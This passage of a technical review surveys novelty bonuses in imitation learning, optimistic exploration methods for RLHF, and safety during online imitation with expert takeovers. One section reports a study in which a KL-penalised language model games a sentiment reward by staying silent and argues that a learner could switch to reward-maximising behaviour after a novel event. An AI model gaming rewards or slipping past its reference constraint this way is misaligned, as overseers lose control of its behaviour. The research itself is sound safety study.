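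The other experiment varied the weight on the demonstration-based bonus. The score rose as the weight fell, from 8,973 at λ = 20 to 11,453 at λ = 10, 11,947 at λ = 5 and 12,600 at λ = 2. Without the bonus it was 3,233. The bonus therefore helped at all four weights, but most at the lowest. Since removing the imitation reward made no difference in Beam Rider, the lower weights probably helped by giving the nearest-neighbour bonus more influence.

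Some of the gain may come from prolonging episodes, since a bonus that is never negative favours longer ones. This would explain why GIRIL also works on a task with little apparent connection to novelty. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, it scored 990 out of 1,000, compared with 613 for GAIL. The episode ends when the pole falls, so the agent has to keep the pole up to continue earning the bonus.

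Yuan, Pun and Chen (2021), in *Hybrid Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give more direct evidence on survival, because they report how long each agent played as well as its score. They compared GIRIL with their own method, HAIRL, which adds an imitation reward with a weight of 0.01 to a prediction-error bonus with a weight of 0.99. HAIRL's prediction model keeps training on the agent's own play, so its bonus is visit-based. Yuan and colleagues counted the score from one life and rescaled each reward in the game to between 0 and 1:

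| Game | Demonstrator: score / steps | GIRIL: score / steps | HAIRL: score / steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 33.8 / 616 | 19.6 / 1,043 | 36.4 / 1,443 |
| Breakout | 51.8 / 1,134 | 37.6 / 1,021 | 60.2 / 1,485 |
| Beam Rider | 18.2 / 2,057 | 44.7 / 4,095 | 50.0 / 5,604 |
| Q*bert | 121.8 / 733 | 30.7 / 56,550 | 77.6 / 12,116 |
| Kung Fu Master | 28.2 / 671 | 42.4 / 1,391 | 51.8 / 1,541 |
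| Seaquest | 12.0 / 559 | 9.0 / 510 | 14.2 / 808 |

Here GIRIL beat the demonstrator in only two of six games. The different scoring may account for some of the change from the original results. In Q*bert, GIRIL's agent survived 77 times as long as the demonstrator but got a quarter of the score, which Yuan and colleagues call procrastination. HAIRL beat the demonstrator in five games, mainly by lasting longer. It played for longer in all five, but its score per step was lower than the demonstrator's in four of them and about the same in Beam Rider.

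HAIRL also weakens the case for inferred intentions, because its bonus does not use the recording. Only the imitation reward does, and it has a weight of 0.01. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the two rewards may differ in scale and Yuan and colleagues did not test the bonus alone. However, they cite an earlier large study in which agents learned to play with no reward except curiosity.

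Some evidence points the other way. Yu and colleagues also trained agents on the prediction errors of a simpler model fitted to the same recordings. Those agents beat the demonstrator in three games, and GIRIL outperformed them in all six games. So what the model learns from the recordings seems to matter. But a better model of the game's mechanics would also have this effect, even if it captured nothing about the player's goals.

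If the driving program had inferred the driver's aim, it might find a quicker route to the same destination. But if it is only seeking prediction errors, it has no incentive to reach the destination. It would get a larger novelty bonus for skidding on the verge than for driving along a quiet stretch of lane, because the skid is harder to predict.

### What a score leaves out

An agent that scores higher than the demonstrator must behave differently, because two policies with the same occupancy earn the same total. The gap in score also sets a minimum for the difference. If episodes have a fixed length and each step earns between 0 and 1, an agent that earns 0.1 more per step than the demonstrator must have at least a tenth of its occupancy distributed differently. The actual difference could be much larger. Even an equal score is almost no evidence that the two behave alike, since two drivers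 can reach the same destination at the same time by entirely different roads.

The main results for GIRIL and ILDE are the agents' true scores and, for ILDE, how quickly agents overtook the demonstrator. These results don't measure how far the agents' behaviour moved from the demonstrations, so they can't show whether an agent used the demonstrator's tactics for longer, found new ones, or exploited a fault in the game, as CCPT's agent did by jumping endlessly.

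Yuan and colleagues track the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrator's in one game, Space Invaders. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It fell steadily during training, even as the agent's score rose, so a novelty-seeking agent can become more successful without moving further from the demonstrator. However, they estimate the distance with a neural network whose weights are limited to a fixed range, which gives the value only up to an unknown scale. The curve therefore shows that the agent moved closer, but not how close it got.

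An average distance would also miss rare events, such as a car that matches the driver for 999 steps and then hits the barrier. To catch these, a researcher would have to record how often the agent enters particular states the demonstrator avoided.

### Many behaviours from a few demonstrations

In the work above, a new behaviour is useful only if it raises the score. Quality-diversity methods look for variety for its own sake, collecting policies that each do the task well in a different way. The collection, called an archive, is a grid whose axes are features of behaviour that the designer chooses. For a two-legged robot, the axes can be the share of time that each foot touches the ground. With 50 divisions per axis, the grid has 2,500 cells, each holding the best policy found so far with that way of walking. The usual measure of success is the total score of all policies in the archive,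 which rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a better policy for a filled one.

Ordinary imitation is poorly suited to this, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*, point out. A reward learned from a few demonstrations is high only near those demonstrations, so it keeps pulling the search back to the same few gaits. Their method, Wasserstein quality-diversity imitation learning, changes the reward in three ways. It compares the learner with the expert in a compressed representation, using the Wasserstein distance, which makes training more stable. It gives the reward model the current foot contacts as an extra input, so that different gaits can have different rewards. And it adds the bonus

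b = 1/(1 + p)

where p is the share of all visits so far that had the same foot contacts as the current step. At any one step each foot is either up or down, so there are four combinations. One that makes up 60% of visits earns 0.63, and one that makes up 5% earns 0.95. If the learner uses the rare combination more, its share rises and its bonus falls. But p can't exceed 1, so the bonus never drops below 0.5, however long training lasts. Yu and colleagues intend this, because they want the search for new gaits to continue until the end. The bonus also pays the robot at least half a point for every step it stays on its feet.

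They gave the learner four demonstrations, chosen to be as different as possible from 500 high-scoring policies. The expert was an existing quality-diversity algorithm that had trained on the true reward. These are the results for the simulated humanoid:

| Method | Cells filled | Average score per policy | Best policy | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, true reward | 50% | 4,570 | 9,691 | 5.71 |
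| Imitation without the bonus | 67% | 2,114 | 8,485 | 3.54 |
| Imitation with the bonus | 75% | 3,447 | 6,875 | 6.40 |

On the humanoid, the learner with the bonus had a total 12% above the expert's because it filled 50% more cells, but its policies were worse on average and its best policy was much worse. On the other two tasks its total was below the expert's, at 3.07 million against 3.64 million on Walker2d and 3.80 million against 6.75 million on HalfCheetah. The learners' figures are averages of three runs. The bonus raised the learner's total by 80% on the humanoid and about 30% on Walker2d, but made little difference on HalfCheetah.

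The same group has a second method, with a bonus that does fade. Wan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, reward whole episodes instead of single steps. At the end of an episode, the program works out which cell the robot's gait belongs to. If that cell is empty, every step of the episode earns an extra 2 points, or 2,000 points for an episode of 1,000 steps. Once a policy occupies the cell, the bonus there is zero. On the humanoid, Wan and colleagues added this bonus to three imitation rewards, including one from DiffAIL, which builds its discriminator from a diffusion model:

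| Imitation reward | Total without bonus (millions) | Total with bonus (millions) | Best policy without bonus | Best policy with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1.86 | 5.31 | 6,278 | 5,140 |
| VAIL | 5.09 | 7.26 | 7,056 | 5,824 |
| DiffAIL | 3.56 | 8.92 | 5,151 | 5,598 |

With the bonus, all three filled more than 93% of the archive. The effect was less consistent on the other tasks. On HalfCheetah, DiffAIL's total hardly changed, and the best GAIL policy's score fell from 5,115 to 2,770. Wan and colleagues expect the best policies to take longer to develop when the search has more cells to improve. Across three rewards and three tasks, the bonus improved the total by a statistically significant amount in five of the nine comparisons.

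DiffAIL's 8.92 million is about 20% more than the expert's 7.38 million in these experiments. But the expert's standard deviation was 2.37 million over three runs, so the lead is well within the normal variation. The expert's total also differs between the two papers, although both used the same algorithm with the true reward. The first method's 6.40 million is higher than the expert's 5.71 million in that paper, but lower than the 7.38 million in this one.

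Wan and colleagues also gave the expert's algorithm the same bonus on top of the true reward, a comparison the Atari experiments lack. With the bonus, the algorithm did better than every imitator on every measure except the share of cells filled. The imitators had been ahead because they had an incentive to explore and the expert did not. Learning from demonstrations gave them no advantage over learning from the true reward.

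Both methods also use the true reward to decide which policies enter the archive, although the learner trains on the imitation reward and the bonus. When Wan and colleagues used the imitation reward for this decision instead, performance dropped significantly, because the imitation reward keeps changing and its errors build up in the archive. A designer who has only demonstrations would therefore get worse results than these.

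The demonstrations still affect how good the policies are. With GAIL and the bonus on the humanoid, four varied demonstrations gave a total of 5.70 million, a single demonstration gave 4.95 million, and the four highest-scoring demonstrations, which were similar to each other, gave only 4.07 million. The bonus led the learner to fill at least 97% of the archive in every case, so the demonstrations influenced how well it walked rather than how widely it explored.

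Such an archive can help an agent recover from damage or adapt to changed surroundings. Wan and colleagues put hurdles of up to 50 centimetres in the humanoid's way, weakened the motor in its left knee, and changed the friction of the ground under a two-legged walker. Without retraining, they tried every policy in the archive under the new conditions and kept the best. Archives built with the bonus did as well as or better than those built without it, though the comparison used only two archives. Choosing a policy for the weakened knee can take up to 2,500 trials, and each trial needs a true score. That is easy in a simulator, but a real robot with a damaged knee might fall in many of the trials.

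## Does a novelty bonus still work when a language model is held close to a reference?

A language model first learns to predict human text, then usually trains on examples of good answers, which is a form of behaviour cloning. The resulting model serves as the reference policy π_ref. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes pairs of answers, a person or another model picks the better of each pair, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A KL penalty with coefficient τ keeps the model close to π_ref throughout. *CDE* used its surprise bonus without such a penalty. In RLHF, a bonus for unfamiliar answers acts on the same probabilities as the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from familiar ones.

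Judges supply comparisons instead of scores, so a designer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that each answer y has a hidden reward r(y), and that y₁ beats y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

An answer whose reward is 2 higher than another's is predicted to win 88% of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer doesn't change it, and comparisons can't reveal such a constant. Yet the constant determines whether one kind of novelty bonus has any effect.

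Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular training method, relies on the exponential form of the best KL-penalised policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The constant cancels in any comparison, so DPO can fit the policy to the judge's choices directly, without a separate reward model. In online DPO, the model keeps writing new pairs for the judge as it trains.

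### Good answers that the model never writes

Online DPO explores only by chance, because it samples from the current model and learns from whatever comes out. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail badly, using an example with one prompt and two possible answers. For any τ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which online DPO has a fixed chance of getting stuck, meaning that every policy it produces in the first ½·e^(1/(8τ)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best KL-penalised score. That is about 134,000 rounds at τ = 0.01 and about 36 billion at τ = 0.005.

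The reason is that the penalty for giving a rare answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the number of samples needed to find it grows in proportion to the rarity. If the reference writes the better answer with probability p, a policy that always gives that answer incurs a penalty of τ·log(1/p). With τ = 0.01 and p of one in 268,000, the penalty is only 0.125, which a modest gain in reward would outweigh. But a model that samples from the reference needs about 268,000 attempts to see the answer once.

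This result describes a worst case. If the reference already gives the good answer one time in ten, ordinary sampling soon finds it. The result applies where the designer has chosen a small τ because the model is meant to go beyond what it copied.

### Three optimistic methods

Three groups proposed nearly the same remedy in May 2024. When several reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, the program should prefer the one that promises the most. Let V(r) be the highest KL-penalised score that any policy could get if r were the true reward. The program then minimises

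(misfit to the comparisons) − λ·V(r)

As in MobILE, optimism that turns out to be wrong still produces useful data, because the judge rejects the overrated answer.

The free constant gets in the way, because V(r) rises by 10 whenever every reward rises by 10. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, remove it by measuring each reward relative to the reward of an answer drawn from the reference. Their method is called SELM. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, whose method is VPO, choose a fixed "calibration" policy π_cal and require the average reward of its answers to be zero. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward then turns the bonus into

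−λτ · (average of log π(y) over answers y from π_cal)

plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. SELM's bonus is the same with π_ref in place of π_cal. XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, arrives at a matching term by analysing text generation as a sequence of choices, one token at a time.

The term lowers the probability of answers that the reference tends to write. Probabilities sum to one, so other answers become more likely, and the comparisons determine which. These bonuses are demonstration-based, since they measure an answer against the copy. Their influence still fades as data arrive. In VPO, for instance, the misfit is a sum over all comparisons so far, so it grows while λ stays fixed.

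All three papers prove that the learner's total shortfall over T comparisons grows at most in proportion to √T, or prove an equivalent result, but the multiplying factors in their bounds differ enormously.

| Method | Factor that can grow exponentially | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SELM | e^M | M, the largest log-ratio between a candidate policy and the reference |
| VPO | e^(2C + C/τ) | C, a limit on the size of the reward's parameters |
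| XPO | e^(2R) | R, the range of the reward |

With C = 1, VPO's factor is about 160,000 at τ = 0.1 and 3.6 billion at τ = 0.05. These are upper limits, and VPO may do far better in practice, but the proof doesn't rule out the slow search that makes online DPO fail. SELM's factor has a similar problem, because a policy that favours rare answers has a large log-ratio by definition.

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which measures how well a single distribution, chosen with hindsight, could cover the answers of all the candidate policies. The guarantee has no explicit exponential in 1/τ. In the two-answer example, coverability is at most 2, however unlikely the better answer is under the reference. However, the bonus makes the training objective non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimise as τ shrinks, which is where the guarantee is most valuable.

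The factor e^(2R) arises separately, because XPO compares each new answer with one from the reference. Suppose two candidates have rewards 8 and 10 above the reference's answer. They beat it 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so the judge's choices hardly distinguish them, even though the better one would win 88% of direct contests between them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, keep contests close by periodically replacing the opponent with a recently trained policy. They also reward the estimated chance of winning instead of the estimated reward. The number of comparisons their method needs grows only polynomially with R.

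Zhang and colleagues tested whether this helps real language models by training Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. Cen and colleagues used a similar procedure and took their DPO scores from the SELM paper. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a stronger model's, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Method, third round | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
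|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 22.2% | 7.46 |
| SELM | 24.3% | 7.61 |
| VPO | 22.2% | 7.61 |

SELM gained two points on AlpacaEval and VPO gained none. SELM beat DPO by 1.5 points on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These effects are small for methods whose theory predicts an exponential saving, but the test prompts may not have required answers that the reference model almost never produces.

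### Does the bonus cancel itself out?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, offer a more troubling explanation. They argue that V(r), used as a bonus, leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was. The proof is short. Under the usual KL penalty,

V(r) = τ · log Σ π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/τ)

with the sum running over all possible answers. Now express the reward through the policy, as DPO does, with r(y) = τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Each term of the sum becomes π_ref(y)·π(y)/π_ref(y), which is just π(y). The terms add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The bonus has vanished and ordinary DPO remains.

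The substitution leaves out the constant c. With c included, V(r) equals c. If nothing fixes c, the program can raise it without limit, so the objective has no minimum. But c can rise equally under any policy, so the bonus still doesn't favour one policy over another. In that sense the argument is right about the unadjusted bonus.

That result no longer holds once something fixes the value of c. Suppose τ = 1 and the reference writes answer A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and no judge has compared the two yet. If c is zero, a policy that writes each answer half the time corresponds to rewards of −0.68 for A and 3.91 for B, and V(r) is zero, as the proof requires. The average reward of the reference's answers is then −0.64. VPO's rule, with the reference as calibration policy, makes that average zero by adding 0.64 to both rewards, so V(r) becomes 0.64. It would be 2.22 for a policy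 that writes B 90% of the time, and zero for the reference itself. The bonus now equals KL(π_ref‖π), so it favours policies that move away from the reference.

So the lemma covers none of the three methods as their papers define them. VPO fixes the value of the constant, SELM's relative reward cancels it, and XPO doesn't start from the unadjusted bonus. Li and colleagues accept in an appendix that SELM's change leaves a working term. They object that VPO's implementation draws its calibration answers from those the judge rejected, whose average reward isn't zero. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a zero average is a convention that some choice of constant satisfies for any fixed set of answers. The real departure from the theory is that the rejected answers change as the model trains, whereas the proof assumes a calibration policy that doesn't depend on the algorithm.

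### Other divergences

Li and colleagues extend the argument to other penalties. Write u for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). A general penalty, called an f-divergence, is the average of f(u) over the reference's answers, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u·log u. The "forward" KL, which is the same divergence with the two policies exchanged, has f(u) = −log u. With the constant left out again, the unadjusted bonus becomes τ times the average of

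u·f′(u) − f(u)

Under forward KL, this term is the average of log u, up to a constant. That average is zero when the policy equals the reference and negative otherwise, so a term meant to encourage exploration pulls the model back toward the reference. In the example, the even split between A and B scores −0.64. The Hellinger distance, another common choice, has the same effect.

Their broadest theorem is too general, however. It extends the claim to every f for which u·f″(u) only rises or only falls, and gives Pearson's chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², as an example. The proof shows that the reference is a stationary point of the bonus, but not that it is a maximum. For chi-squared, the bonus is the average of u² − 1, which is lowest at the reference, so it pushes the policy away from the reference.

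Fixing the constant so that the reference's answers have an average reward of zero helps here too. The bonus becomes τ times the average of (u − 1)·f′(u) − f(u), which, for any strictly convex f, is zero at the reference and positive everywhere else. Under forward KL, the even split now scores +0.32 instead of −0.64. The adjusted bonus still doesn't satisfy every definition of optimism. Li and colleagues require the push towards an answer to weaken steadily as the reference makes that answer more likely. Under forward KL, the adjusted bonus fails that test for answers the policy already writes more than twice as often as the reference does.

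### The corrected bonus and its tests

Their own correction, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference as well, in a way that offsets the pull of the penalty. Under the usual KL penalty, the simplest version comes down to

−λτ · (average of π(y) over answers y from π_ref)

GEB's −π(y) bonus pushes against each answer in proportion to how often the reference writes it. In the example, it pushes against A 99 times as hard as against B, so probability moves to B. Other versions replace −π(y) with 1/π(y) or another decreasing function. Choosing 1 − log π(y) gives the term used in SELM and XPO, so these methods, which the GEB paper criticises, are special cases of GEB.

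Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds, with a reward model as judge. The figures below are each method's win rate, in percent, against the untrained model on new prompts, under the usual KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

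The earlier methods' scores are sometimes above DPO's and sometimes below. DPO's own score had a standard deviation of about one point over five runs, so those differences could easily be due to chance. GEB's gains look more solid, with p-values below 0.05 in 13 of 18 comparisons with DPO across two models, three penalties and three versions of the bonus. Li and colleagues also tested the unadjusted bonus. Under the usual KL penalty, its scores are identical to DPO's, as the algebra implies. Under the Hellinger and forward KL penalties, it did worse than DPO in three cases out of four, which fits their account.

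The gains are harder to interpret because the main runs applied the bonus only to answers that the judge had rejected. Preference training already lowers the probability of rejected answers, so part of the improvement may have little to do with exploration. When the bonus covered all answers, GEB's lead over DPO on Mistral fell from 1.3 to 2.6 points down to 1.1 to 1.4 points. The variety of the wording also barely changed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0% with DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% with GEB.

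Li and colleagues used mathematics problems to test rare answers more directly. They started with about 17,000 problems and removed those that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000 whose correct answers it seldom wrote. They trained models on these, then gave each model 16 attempts at every problem in three other sets.

| Problem set | DPO | GEB, three versions |
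|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

These gains are several times larger than those on ordinary prompts, as we would expect from the exponential result. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, where the reference seldom chose the best one, DPO settled on an inferior action, while all three versions of GEB found the best. Both tests support adding a working novelty bonus when good answers are rare. But neither included SELM, VPO or XPO, so they don't show whether the corrected form beats the logarithmic one.

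### Optimism from measured uncertainty

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) achieves optimism under general f-divergences without using V(r). Its bonus for a comparison is the largest disagreement between any two candidate reward functions about that comparison, relative to how much the same two functions have disagreed about past comparisons. This bonus is visit-based and shrinks as the judge settles the disagreements. Each disagreement is about a difference between two rewards, so the free constant cancels from the start.

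With this bonus, the learner's total shortfall over T comparisons is at most of order

(1/τ) · C_f · d · log(N·T)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures how long new comparisons can go on surprising the learner, and C_f depends on the penalty. The growth is roughly logarithmic, against √T for the earlier methods, for the same reason as in Dually Regularized AIL: a small error costs only its square. C_f is 1 for the usual KL penalty, below 1 when the designer adds a chi-squared term to it, and at least 1 for forward KL. The proof requires that the reference give every answer some probability, and it excludes a few penalties, such as pure chi-squared.

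So the failure that Li and colleagues describe comes from a particular bonus, and optimism itself is compatible with a wide range of penalties. But measuring the disagreement means solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round, which using V(r) was supposed to avoid. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm that samples answers whose probability would change most if the estimated reward were slightly wrong. Under the usual KL penalty, this means sampling from a mixture of the current policy and versions of it tilted towards high and low estimated rewards.

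Wu and colleagues ran simulations with only ten actions. The second algorithm did best, but plain sampling from the current policy was competitive, which they attribute to the randomness that the penalty preserves. This doesn't contradict the exponential result, because sampling can search ten actions reasonably well unless the reference makes the best one extremely improbable. It is still a poor way to find an answer that turns up once in 268,000 attempts.

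### What a small divergence still permits

The discussion so far treats the KL penalty as an obstacle to useful exploration. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) raises the opposite concern, that the penalty may permit behaviour the demonstrator would never show. If π_ref were the demonstrator, the penalty would be infinite for any action the demonstrator never takes. But π_ref is a learned prediction of the demonstrator, and a good predictor's estimates of what a person would do are uncertain in circumstances the data don't cover.

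Suppose the predictor is Bayesian and averages over many hypotheses about the demonstrator, giving more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the demonstrator always behaves normally. Another is that it behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the recordings equally well, so the demonstrations can't reduce the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first. That relative weight depends on how much longer the second takes to describe. If it takes 20 extra bits, its weight is about one millionth of the first's.

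Once the event occurs, a learner that follows the second hypothesis has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most about log(2²⁰), or 13.9. Nearly all of this comes from the switch, because the predictor then observes behaviour that matches the second hypothesis and assigns a high probability to more of it. This limit is the same for 100 steps as for 100,000, and over the longer run it averages about 0.00014 per step. Cohen and colleagues make the argument precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program. They also prove that, in practice, there will always be simple events that have never happened before. A novelty bonus could make matters worse, because it rewards the learner for bringing such events about.

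In a practical test, they fine-tuned a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The teacher's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and a KL penalty held it close to the original model, which had only been trained to predict text. The trained teacher tended to leave its turns empty. A real teacher wouldn't do that, but once a transcript contains a few empty turns, a text predictor gives further empty turns a higher probability, so staying silent adds little to the KL penalty. The change in behaviour was more marked in longer conversations with the same total KL allowance.

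The experiment shows a simple, lightly penalised habit taking over, which is milder than the failure in the theory. Cohen and colleagues accept that the systems they tested were too weak to show that failure exactly. The theory also assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor, and a neural network may generalise differently after an unfamiliar event. Still, the theory reveals a problem that no choice of τ removes. At τ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.125 for the good answer that the reference writes once in 268,000 attempts and at most 0.139 for the switch, so a penalty weak enough to allow that answer can hardly prevent the switch.

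## How often do agents reach hazardous states while imitating online?

An online imitator acts in the environment before it can act well, so during training it may reach hazardous states that the finished policy would avoid. A hazardous state causes damage or a safety violation, or leaves the agent unable to recover. How often this happens depends on the task, the supervision and what the researchers count. A drone that learned to fly through dense forest still failed about once every 40 metres after training. A simulated car with an expert ready to take over had almost no safety violations, even while learning. The studies below that count hazards don't use novelty bonuses, so they can't show how much danger a bonus adds.

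If the driving program leaves its lane and hits the crash barrier, this may be a mistake by a policy that has not yet learned to stay in the lane, even though the reward favours it.

The learned reward could also be wrong in states that neither the expert nor the learner has visited, because the discriminator has no training data there and must extrapolate. GAIL's reward is −log D, so if D is 0.5 in the lane and 0.3 on the unvisited verge, the reward per step is about 0.7 in the lane and 1.2 on the verge. The car then has an incentive to leave the lane until the discriminator has seen enough driving on the verge to learn that only the learner goes there.

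When a car leaves the road during online imitation, the cause may be a faulty learned reward or a novelty bonus for going somewhere unfamiliar. A crash log isn't enough to tell which, because in both cases the car leaves the road to get more reward. With a visit-based bonus, that incentive also fades after enough visits. Telling the two causes apart takes an experiment that changes either the bonus or the learned reward and keeps the other fixed.

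### A drone among trees

DAgger has neither a learned reward nor a bonus, so its crashes come from the learner's own errors. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to dodge trees. The drone flew forward at a constant speed, and the policy chose only how fast to move left or right, mostly using images from a single cheap camera.

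After the first round, the pilot labelled the learner's flights with a joystick that did not control the drone. This was awkward for someone used to seeing the effect of each movement, and the pilot tended to turn too sharply. Ross and colleagues therefore added an on-screen line showing roughly where the command would have sent the drone. They also let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed.

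The pilot could take over or force an emergency landing to prevent a crash, and a light tether held the drone outdoors. The pilot's interventions keep the most dangerous situations out of the training data. DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays within the region the pilot allows.

On 11 fixed indoor courses, the pilot had to intervene on fewer courses after each round of training, and on none after the third. Outdoors, failures remained common:

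| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | One per 12 × 12 m | One per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Distance per failure after training | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| Same, leaving out foliage and trees outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Human pilot | Over 220 m without a failure | About 80 m per failure |

At one failure per 50 metres, the drone would have failed about 16 times in the 800 metres of test flights in the park. The drone in the dense forest did almost as well, perhaps because it had a better camera.

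In the park, 29% of failures involved a tree outside the camera's narrow view, typically one that the drone had just dodged and then hit sideways. Another 32% involved branches, leaves and other hard-to-see objects. More training won't teach a policy to avoid a tree that its camera doesn't show. So even in a study that rules out a faulty reward, many of the "learner's errors" result from missing information.

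### Letting an expert take over

Later methods hand control to an expert before the learner does any damage. They differ mainly in who decides when.

In SafeDAgger, a second network determines whether the learner or the expert drives. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained this network to predict whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives and the program adds those states to the training data. Otherwise the learner drives. They used a racing simulator, and the expert was a program with full information about the road and the other cars.

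On three test tracks, even a cloned policy drove perfectly when the network could switch to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly alone, while ordinary DAgger improved more slowly. Zhang and Cho conclude that SafeDAgger lets a learner train "without any catastrophic experience". But their damage figures come from test laps, and they don't report how many crashes occurred during training. A difference in steering is also an imperfect sign of danger, because a small difference beside a barrier can be more dangerous than a large one on an empty road.

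In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human expert watched the learner drive. When the car seemed to be getting into danger, the expert took the wheel, steered back to safety and pressed a button to return control. The program recorded labels only while the expert was driving.

They compared this with a version of DAgger that chooses at random, at every step, whether the expert's action or the learner's takes effect. The probability of using the expert's action started at 85% and fell to about 44% by the fifth round. Kelly and colleagues suspect that such switching feels to a driver like a delay in the controls, which makes the labels worse. In simulation, DAgger's crash rates did become unstable in the later rounds.

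Kelly and colleagues also tested the trained policies on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned policy had one collision and six road departures in about a kilometre. DAgger's policy had one of each over a similar distance, and HG-DAgger's had none. They acknowledge that this is very little data. If collisions happen at random, a policy that averages one per kilometre still has a 37% chance of none in any given kilometre. The figures also come from evaluations of the trained policies, so they don't measure how often the car got into danger during training.

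HG-DAgger requires a person to watch all the time, which is impractical with many robots. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot's own program hands control to a person when a state is novel or risky. A state counts as novel if several policies, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations, disagree about what to do. It counts as risky if a separate network estimates that the robot is unlikely to complete the task from there. The designer sets how often handovers should happen, such as on 1% of steps, and the program sets both thresholds to match. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's own and the estimated risk is low.

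In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty trigger or the risk trigger reduced the robot's successes to 49, so novelty alone was a poor guide to when it needed help. Hoque and colleagues explain that some situations are difficult even though they are familiar, such as when the ring has to go over the peg.

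A failure in that task means only that the ring wasn't on the peg in time. The main results contain no count of collisions or excessive force. They do include takeovers, which averaged 0.88 per successful training episode, but some of those may have prevented damage and others may have been unnecessary.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) comes closer to answering the question, because its evaluation includes safety violations during training. In its method, EGPO, a competent driving policy acts as a guardian. The guardian takes over to keep the learner out of dangerous states, and its driving serves as a demonstration. The learner gradually shifts towards actions that the guardian accepts, so takeovers become rarer. EGPO is a reinforcement learning method, so it is only partly an example of imitation.

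During training, EGPO's safety cost per episode was almost zero. It was lower than that of three reinforcement learning methods that limit safety costs without a guardian, and even lower than the expert's. It is odd that a learner should be safer than the expert supervising it. One possible reason is that drivers accumulate less cost per episode when their episodes are short or they drive slowly.

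In tests after training, a cloned policy had a lower safety cost than EGPO's policy. However, it averaged 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO's, and often failed to reach its destination.

The EGPO results are good evidence that a competent guardian prevents violations. They can't show what caused the dangers it averted, because the compared methods differ in rewards, data and supervision all at once. The approach also needs an expert already good at the specific task, a limitation that *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) notes.

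A low crash count under supervision therefore has to be read alongside the number of takeovers. If a guardian intervenes 50 times and the car never crashes, the learner may still have been heading for 50 crashes. Takeovers also don't help against dangers the supervisor doesn't notice. Kelly and colleagues rule out HG-DAgger for tasks where a person can't quickly spot an unsafe situation and react. A person may also avoid some dangerous action sequences only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when a learner begins one.

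### When the learned reward is at fault

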